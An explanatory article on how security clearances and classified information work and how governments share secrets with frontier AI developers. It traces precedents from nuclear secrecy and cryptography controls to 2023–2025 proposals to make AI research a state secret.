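# Security clearances and classified information channels between governments and AI developers

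## How classified information and security clearances work

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret and restricted to authorised people. A security clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see such information up to a stated level. Governments developed both for soldiers, diplomats, spies and weapons makers. Since 2024 the United States and, in its own way, Britain have extended them to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Some employees of these companies now hold clearances, and the companies' models run on classified military networks. Government laboratories test the models against secret questions, and agencies warn the companies about foreign spies.

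Without classified channels, governments learn much of what they know about frontier AI models from the developers. Such channels might change that, or they might only bring governments and developers closer together out of public view. The outcome depends largely on which facts a government can find out without taking a company's word. That depends on what information can pass through a channel, to whom and how fast, and the rules on this are old, detailed and mostly public.

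### Levels and compartments

President Barack Obama set the present American classification levels in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The level depends on how much harm an official expects from a leak. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and if there is significant doubt, must choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. The information must also fall within one of eight categories. Those most relevant to AI are intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.

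To read a classified document, a person needs a high enough clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. The need-to-know rule limits cleared people to the secrets that a particular task requires. Compartments restrict access further. Sensitive compartmented information, mostly about intelligence sources and methods, has its own access lists. So do special access programmes, which a few senior officials may create when ordinary controls are too weak for an exceptional threat. An agency could put AI test results in a compartment closed to most officials with Top Secret clearances, including officials who work on AI.

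Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate system. It is called Restricted Data and is secret by law from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The Department of Energy decides who may see it, under its own procedure in federal regulations. The department's Q clearance requires the same tier of investigation as a Top Secret clearance, and its lower L clearance requires the same tier as Secret. Testing whether a chatbot can help someone design a warhead requires graders who know the right answers, and those people hold Q clearances.

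Britain sorts government information into Official, Secret and Top Secret. Its Security Check allows regular access to Secret material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting allows regular access to Top Secret.

### How a person gets a clearance

People cannot apply for an American security clearance on their own. A government agency has to need their work, either directly or through a company with a classified contract. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires the company to first establish that an employee's access is essential to a classified contract, and bars it from collecting clearances in advance to build "a cache of cleared employees".

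The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, gives fingerprints and proves citizenship. Investigators, most of them from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then check records and conduct interviews, and some agencies add a polygraph test. During adjudication, an official weighs the file against published guidelines and decides whether access is "clearly consistent" with national security interests. Finally, the candidate signs the nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. The agreement is with the government, not the employer, and it binds for life, even if the candidate later leaves the company or loses the clearance.

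Checks continue after a clearance is granted. Automated searches of official records have largely replaced the old reinvestigation every five years, and this continuous vetting now covers about 984,000 people in industry.

All this takes most of a year. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reported the latest DCSA figures for industry applicants in September 2026:

| First clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
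|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Official figures show much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts investigations at 60 days for the group that includes Top Secret and 40 for the group that includes Secret, down from 157 and 68. But those figures exclude adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that they also combine contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits, which shifts the averages. The industry figures are a better guide for an engineer at an AI company. Processing for jobs inside the intelligence agencies takes even longer, averaging nine to twelve months according to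 the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

If nothing adverse turns up early on, the government can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, while the full investigation continues.

Non-citizens generally cannot get a clearance. Under the eCFR manual, companies must make every effort to keep them out of work that may involve classified information. The one exception is a limited access authorisation, for rare cases in which a foreigner has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. Even then, the person cannot see Top Secret material, Restricted Data, intelligence information or anything that officials have not approved for release to their country. The concern is that a foreign citizen may owe loyalty to another state or have family within its reach. LawAI, a legal research group,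 found in a study of emergency staffing that the citizenship rule excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in America, and that the standards on past drug use may put off others, especially in Silicon Valley. Companies' vetting of their own foreign staff is separate from clearance, and *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) favours a risk-based approach to it.

### Companies, rooms and networks

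A company needs its own facility clearance before it can hold classified material or do classified work. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, security officer and the official who watches for insider threats must all hold clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.

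The company must also be free of foreign control, or accept measures that neutralise it. A company is under foreign control if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or damage classified work. Ordinary foreign investment does not disqualify a company, but a developer that gave a foreign state fund a board seat should expect questions about what the fund could influence.

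A company needs a further approval to store classified material on its premises. Classified papers are kept in approved safes or an alarmed closed area, and eCFR safeguarding rules require enough Secret-cleared staff at the monitoring station to watch every alarmed area. Compartmented intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to a stricter standard.

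Classified computer networks are isolated from the public internet. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, reported that one belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, breaks codes and protects other agencies' classified networks, went down in November 2026, possibly because of software upgrades. On its public service, an AI developer can update a model whenever it likes and look for misuse in the traffic. On an isolated network, a new version has to go in through a controlled transfer, and the developer ordinarily sees only what the customer lets its cleared staff see.

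### One Secret report, step by step

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has tried to steal a developer's model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. The agency marks its report Secret because the details would show how it found out. An engineer who guards the weights should read the report. If the company has never done classified work, the engineer would ordinarily get access through the following steps.

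1. The agency decides that the company should have the report, and puts a classified contract or a similar agreement in place. If part of the intelligence came from another agency that marked it as needing permission, that agency has to consent.
2. The agency sponsors the company for a facility clearance. The company names its responsible managers and sends in their applications, and officials examine its ownership.
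3. The company puts the engineer forward as well. The two processes can run side by side, but the engineer gets no access until both succeed. At the current average the engineer's own Secret clearance takes 197 days, unless temporary eligibility comes first.
4. The engineer signs the nondisclosure agreement and takes training in how to protect secrets and in the penalties for failing to.
5. Someone responsible for the report confirms the need-to-know. An engineer who guards the weights has one. A colleague with the same clearance who works on speech recognition does not.
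6. The engineer reads the report in an approved room, which will be in a government building if the company has no permission to store secrets. The phone stays outside, and so do any notes.

After that the engineer may discuss the report only with people who also have a clearance at Secret or above, a signed agreement and a need-to-know for this subject. That might mean the company's security officer and one or two cleared colleagues. The engineer may not discuss it with the rest of the security team, however senior, or with a chief executive who lacks a clearance. The same spies may be targeting a rival developer, but a clearance alone does not entitle an engineer there to hear about the report, and the agency would have to arrange that briefing. These restrictions still apply if a newspaper publishes the contents, because a leak does not declassify anything. An engineer who thinks the report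 should not be secret can challenge the marking through the agency's own procedure.

Fixing the weakness will probably take people who cannot be told why they are fixing it. The usual remedy is to prepare a second version of the material. The White House order of 2009 directs agencies, where practicable, to prepare material at the lowest possible classification level or in unclassified form, so the company might receive a plain list of accounts to lock and addresses to block. The company can use the list immediately, but it has to trust the agency, because nobody without a clearance can examine the evidence behind it.

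Officials can shorten this process. The industrial rules do not stop an agency from granting access directly to an individual it has chosen, so it could clear the engineer itself without a facility clearance. According to CustomsMobile's *DHS CCIPP*, the Department of Homeland Security runs a programme for critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants, in which it clears people at private companies and does much of the security officer's job itself. In an emergency, when there is an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without a clearance. An ongoing theft of model weights might or might not meet that test.

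### Secrets that belong to the company

Most of what an AI developer keeps secret is not classified. Under the White House order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. A company's weights, training methods and unpublished research normally meet none of those conditions, even if they could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The main exception is Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it is created. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to restrain competition or spare an organisation embarrassment.

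The company's information is protected as a trade secret, meaning knowledge that has commercial value because rivals lack it. When a developer shows such material to a government, the two sides usually sign a commercial nondisclosure agreement. The agreement binds the officials who receive the material, but the company can still publish it or let the government do so. By contrast, only the government can release classified information, and an employee who discloses it without authority may go to prison. Some statutory schemes fall between the two. The Federal Register (2022) describes one, based on a 2002 law, in which Homeland Security follows set procedures for infrastructure information that companies hand over voluntarily.

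A single test can involve both trade secrets and classified information. If government scientists test a commercial model with secret questions, the model is the company's trade secret, while the questions and the score can be classified. The company may then be unable to publish a finding about its own product, and the government may be unable to publish how the product works. Both would have to agree to disclosure before the public could compare the finding with the company's claims.

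### Four kinds of channel

The arrangements between governments and frontier developers since 2024 are of four main kinds, and some agreements combine several.

| Channel | What the developer gives | What the government gives |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | Technical advice on secret problems | Secret briefings |
| Classified evaluations | Access to a model, sometimes before release | Some of the results, if officials choose to share them |
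| Threat intelligence | Reports of attacks and misuse on its own systems | Warnings about foreign hackers, spies and copying of its models |
| Models on classified networks | The model, and engineers to maintain it | Payment and some feedback, while the users' data stays inside |

When a company's staff hold clearances, officials can describe the real problem to them and will get a more useful answer, but the government still depends on the company for that answer. Threat intelligence gives the government knowledge of its own, since an agency that watches foreign hackers may know about a theft before the victim does. That knowledge is mainly about the thieves and includes little about what the stolen model can do.

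Classified evaluations come closest to an independent check on a model's abilities. The current American scheme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026. The order provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA designates a model as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under terms that protect the developers' intellectual property. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government can learn something about a model that the developer did not tell it, and can withhold that finding from the developer. But the scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing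 requirement. Government testers can measure only the models they receive, so they have to ask whether the developer has a stronger one in-house.

Officials who use a model on classified networks get long experience with it on their own work, which may teach them things no benchmark would. But using the finished product doesn't show them how the company made it.

That last gap is now a matter of policy debate because developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they do this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule would give the US government more information about work it cannot now observe directly. The disclosures would still be the companies' own accounts, unless officials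 also had the right to inspect the machines and records behind them.

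## Secrecy over private research before AI, 1946 to 2022

American classification rules usually don't cover dangerous knowledge when it first arises in a company or university. Congress and the security agencies have tried to get around that limit since 1946. They made one subject secret by statute, pressed researchers in another to submit their papers for review, and used the patent office to stop some inventors from disclosing their work. Later they also shared secrets with companies in the hope of making networks safer.

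### Nuclear weapons

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. In April 1940, American scientists agreed among themselves not to publish work on fission that might help Germany. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, recounts how their silence alerted the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign journals and saw that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading physicists no longer appeared in them. He inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay.

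Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, of December 1945, favoured the free spread of basic science and allowed controls only on related technical information. Then news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. In April 1946 McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate science from technique and changed the title of the bill's section on information from "dissemination" to "control". It also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Alex Wellerstein calls the provision "draconian" on his history blog, Restricted Data (2013).

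This reversed the usual procedure, in which information is open until an official classifies it. The commission worked on the assumption that information was "born classified" (now usually "born secret"), though it never used the phrase. The senators behind the law did not expect the secrecy to last long. They wrote in their report that the secrets were matters that "other nations can and will discover", and that the protection grew weaker every day.

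By 1953 companies wanted access to reactor technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them see some Restricted Data if they accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. It left the 1946 act's definition of Restricted Data essentially unchanged. It also required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy to report it to the commission or apply for a patent within 90 days. Both acts concern only nuclear data, but in the 2020s people began to ask whether a similar law could cover AI research.

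The main test of the doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The magazine refused to let the government rewrite the article. On 9 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) temporarily barred publication of any Restricted Data it contained. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the article threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

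The injunction lasted until September. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government abandoned the case after newspapers published the secret information, and the magazine ran the article in November. A settlement in 1980 released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The government promised not to prosecute, the magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000, and the judge refused to strike his orders from the record.

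No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. A judge stopped publication of the article for six months, which supporters of secrecy can cite, but the information came out anyway because people outside the government could reconstruct it. Readers of the article still lacked plutonium and enriched uranium, and controls on those materials did not depend on keeping the physics secret.

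### Codes and ciphers

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, had no equivalent of Restricted Data, but the NSA still tried to restrain academic work on it. In April 1977, two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff replied that they had checked two years earlier and found that no such directive covered research. The officials said they "would have to get a law passed".

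A few months later an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers due at a coming symposium might break the arms export law. He gave only his home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the institute went ahead with the symposium, and that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would defend them if the matter went to court. It adds that the government took no action and that a Senate committee later found Meyer had acted on his own.

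In 1978 the NSA used patent law to have secrecy orders placed on two private inventions. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, who faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles. The other was a cheap voice scrambler that engineers in Seattle hoped to sell. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government lifted them within months. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself, because his reviewers disagreed about it and he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favor of national security.

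Inman chose to argue in public, which no NSA director had done before. In an interview with the journal *Science* in October 1978 and a speech in January 1979, he described two dangers. Foreign governments might learn from published research that their codes were weak, and academics might stumble on principles that American codes relied on. He suggested that the government might need power to restrict publication even inside the United States, on these conditions:

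- The restriction would cover only a "central core" of critical information likely to cause discernible harm.
- The rules would be as clear as secrecy allowed.
- The government would carry the burden of proof and of obtaining a court's approval, perhaps from a special court able to handle secrets.
- Anyone who lost money would receive full and prompt compensation.

In May 1978, the Justice Department had already advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. It thought a review of papers before publication might survive in court if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the first part of this advice. The White House did not release the opinion, and a House subcommittee published it in 1980.

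Congress never gave Inman the power he wanted. Instead, the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek clearances, so its academic members could not examine the evidence for secrecy and accepted the need for it as a working hypothesis. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would explain any requested changes as far as it could. An author who objected could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could publish regardless of the panel's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He saw no reliable line between basic research and working systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead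 to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme, a fair number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found national security implications in two and settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. The scheme had little effect on what people published, but the count leaves out any paper whose author chose not to submit it. The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might slip through.

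Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, and most of them worked together. It also had an agency that knew the subject and used it every day. Few papers caused problems. The scheme is still the closest precedent for the pause on AI codebreaking research in late 2026.

The government had more control over research that it funded. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused, fearing that the NSA might later classify his results. The foundation gave him the grant that December, but required him to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected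 to the same wording for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a milder version.

Throughout these years, outsiders had to take the NSA's word for the danger. Inman told the subcommittee that no public idea he had examined was new to the government, a claim the House Committee on Government Operations called virtually impossible to verify. He was partly right, since British government codebreakers had worked out the essentials of public-key encryption, the academics' major discovery, by 1973 and kept it secret until 1997. But the committee recalled the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government showed a judge a decoded North Vietnamese message as its gravest example of what publication would reveal. A *Washington Post* reporter in the room found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings.

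Export controls on encryption outlasted the review scheme. American rules treated encryption as a weapon of war and required a licence to export it or the technical data behind it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials applied the restriction to open scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that a talk became an export if a foreigner was in the audience. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that civilian cryptography was advancing despite the restrictions. It also warned that poorly protected civilian communications were themselves a security risk.

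The best-known challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. Before it could do so, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. The government had other reasons to relax them, because American companies were losing business to foreign sellers of encryption and online commerce needed encryption. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the principle.

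### Patent secrecy orders

The orders against Davida and the Seattle engineers were issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so a published patent can serve as instructions. Congress had let officials withhold patents in wartime. The 1951 act made that power permanent when a peace treaty with Japan was about to end secrecy for the inventions then covered.

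The patent office first screens applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects. The most recent version that the public can read, from 1971, includes chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats (Nestor, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, 2026). The office sends matching applications to a defence agency. If the head of that agency believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office must issue a secrecy order (USPTO, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025). While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. The penalties for disclosure are a fine, prison and loss of the patent claim. An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can petition for release, but the patent office forwards their petitions to the defence agency, which decides them.

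The patent office's figures, which Aftergood compiles in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show how many orders are in force:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |

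*Your patent sucks*, a video on patent practice, reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force in 2025 and 18 new ones that year on private inventors. Most orders cover inventions by government laboratories or contractors. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the NSA requested only two.

Private inventors under secrecy orders have had little protection. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. The Defense Department had received 29 claims for compensation since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and the House Committee on Government Operations judged the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Orders could also remain in force after the reasons for them had ended. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application stayed in place until February 1975.

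The system's greatest weakness is that it covers only patent applicants. Inman admitted this, adding that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in a journal instead. A company that keeps a method as a trade secret never submits it to the patent office. Nestor adds that a 2013 change in patent law gave inventors more room to disclose an invention before applying, so an order may arrive after the information is already public.

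### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In the early 1980s officials worried that Soviet agents were collecting American scientific research. According to the magazine Physics Today, they used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the losses in 1982 and concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities and open publication.

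President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. Under this policy, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, preferably before it awards the grant. The policy was meant to rule out a middle category of unclassified research that officials still discourage people from sharing.

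Scientists welcomed the directive but soon noticed its exceptions. Agencies must periodically review existing grants for possible classification, so an open project can later become secret. Restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes" also still apply, including export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified a loophole in the directive and in the accompanying memorandum to the cabinet. The policy lasted nonetheless. In 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies to stop placing security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, and a later memorandum repeated the instruction.

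The directive applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories when scientists would ordinarily publish the results. It expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it neither protects a company's unpublished experiments from government control nor gives anyone a right to see them.

### Giving secrets to companies

By 2011 foreign hackers were stealing weapons designs from defence contractors, and the NSA held information that might have stopped some of them. Much of it was signatures, patterns that identify malicious code. The signatures were secret because hackers who knew which ones the NSA recognised could change their tools. The Defense Department began a 90-day pilot with about 20 companies, giving classified signatures to the contractors or to their internet carriers. The carriers used the signatures to filter incoming email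 and divert traffic bound for hostile sites, which could protect a contractor without its own engineers seeing the signatures.

Halfway through the scheme, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn praised its results. Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* reports that he cited hundreds of new signatures and hundreds of attempted intrusions stopped. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he announced plans on the same occasion to extend the scheme to the rest of the defence industry and parts of critical infrastructure.

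Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, commissioned by the department to study the pilot, were less impressed. Of 52 cases of malicious activity that the pilot detected, only two were found using NSA data that the companies did not already have, according to *Washington Post* figures relayed by ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. The hundreds of blocked attempts that Lynn cited may not be comparable with these 52 cases, but he was promoting a programme he had already decided to expand, while the study measured what the secret data added. The participants included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which already had capable security teams. According to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, the study found more benefit for companies with less mature defences. It also found that carriers could be trusted with the data and that the government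 did not need to monitor private networks directly.

In 2013 President Obama opened a similar service to operators of critical infrastructure and ordered faster clearances for their staff. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the service had been slow to expand and that its threat information was inconsistent in quality. Faster clearances also did not help a power company's uncleared engineers, who still could not hear the details of a secret warning.

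RAND, a research institute, found that most established protections for the defence industry focused on classified networks, and that contractors' unclassified networks had become an attractive way in for thieves.

The NSA later put more effort into practical help for small contractors. Its free security services now cover about 1,000 companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program*. Some are AI companies whose models the Defense Department is adopting, and many have hardly any security staff. One service, which tests a company's network by attacking it, found 50,000 weaknesses at 200 contractors. A company's engineers can fix these weaknesses without the clearances they would need for a secret briefing.

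## Calls to make frontier AI research a state secret, 2023 to 2025

In the early 2020s the leading AI companies largely stopped publishing their methods, so the most valuable research in the field became the trade secrets of a few firms, outside the classification system. Some people who expected AI to determine military power wanted the government to guard this research as it had guarded research on the atomic bomb.

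Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online in June 2024. The essay made him known well beyond AI safety circles, according to Fortune (2025), and he went on to run an AI investment fund of about $1.5 billion. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, could arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would follow soon after. His argument depends heavily on that timeline.

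### Weights and algorithmic secrets

*Lock Down the Labs*, the essay's chapter on security, names two things a foreign state would want to steal. The first is a model's weights, files that can run to terabytes but that anyone with unrestricted access could copy easily, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out. The second is what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power.

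He thought the algorithmic secrets needed protection first. Stolen weights from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would soon be out of date, while a discovery about training can improve every later model. He estimated that such discoveries make the same computing power go about three times as far each year (half an order of magnitude), which compounds to tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four. If American developers could keep their discoveries secret for two to four years, a Chinese rival would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power to keep up. He guessed that American export controls on chips, by contrast, raised Chinese computing costs only about threefold. The calculation assumes that Chinese researchers would make few of the same discoveries on their own.

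Aschenbrenner described the companies' defences as hardly better than a typical startup's. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that some talked about them at parties. Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states. According to an indictment, a Google employee stole AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and uploading the notes as PDF files. Aschenbrenner also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research, though Andreessen called this his own assumption.

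Companies could fix some of this without help. Trading firms keep strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation, and Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one discovery. But he did not think a company could hold off a state that made theft its first priority. Only the government can threaten leakers with prison or subject staff to the most intense vetting, and only its agencies know in depth how other states attack. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND for the similar judgement that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights without government help.

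The protection he had in mind for AGI included:

- data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like secure military bases, including those that run finished models;
- offices for all research staff inside SCIFs, the secure rooms used for compartmented intelligence;
- security clearances, integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit;
- strict need-to-know, and sign-off by several people before anyone runs code;
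- regular trial attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

He warned that American developers would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast because thieves and victims both have little reason to disclose a theft.

Aschenbrenner used the atomic bomb as a historical precedent. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and ruled graphite out. With no American figures to check against, the Germans chose heavy water, a mistake that he believes doomed their project. But in the Soviet Union, Flyorov inferred from the same silence in the journals that a bomb was possible. The existence of AI research was never secret, so only its methods could be kept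 from rivals.

### A government-led project

Another chapter, *The Project*, predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner insists that this is mainly a forecast, but also argues that the alternatives are worse. He thinks the government would not have to nationalise the developers. He imagines a joint venture between them, cloud companies and the state, in which the government would work with the companies much as the Defense Department works with Boeing. The developers would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

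Besides preventing theft, Aschenbrenner wants the project to keep superintelligence under government control. He thinks it would be the most powerful weapon in existence, at least at first, and that no chief executive should control it alone. Elected governments already control nuclear weapons under laws and institutions that have lasted for generations, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He would still let companies sell civilian products once the danger had passed, as Boeing built its 707 airliner on technology from military bombers.

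Such a project would end the government's reliance on what companies tell it, because officials would be inside the organisation doing the work. Everyone else would know less than before. Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem and did not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from most of Congress and even from the vice president. He expected Congress to approve the funding and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

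### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay appeared, a body that advises Congress on China proposed something that sounded similar. The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked Congress for two things in particular:

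- broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them;
- a "DX rating" for items the AI industry needs, the top priority in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

The commissioners modeled their recommendation on the Manhattan Project's scale and urgency, but it does not mention classification, clearances or secure sites. The closest they came to calling for secrecy was a separate proposal to bar China-based investors from board seats and information rights in strategic technology companies, partly to reduce espionage.

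Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said that the programme "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time and should not count on intelligence agencies for a warning. The commission itself was less alarmed, finding that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, though China was advancing fast.

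Government contracts could lead to secrecy that the commissioners never requested. Research that a company does for an agency counts as information produced for the government, which officials may classify.

### Andreessen's account of a White House meeting

Andreessen, whose worries about Chinese spying Aschenbrenner had quoted, was appalled by the idea of classifying AI. In a July 2024 podcast about why they were backing Donald Trump for president, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz said they had warned Biden administration officials that regulating AI as a technology could mean banning kinds of mathematics. Fortune (2024) quoted Andreessen's account of the officials' answer, which he called "verbatim". In his telling, they said that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that "we will classify any area of math"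 that seemed to be leading somewhere bad.

This is one side's recollection of a private conversation, and Andreessen and Horowitz tell it differently. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, Horowitz says he argued that restricting AI models amounts to outlawing some mathematics, and that the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s. The official claims the power to impose such restrictions in Horowitz's version, but comes close to announcing a plan in Andreessen's.

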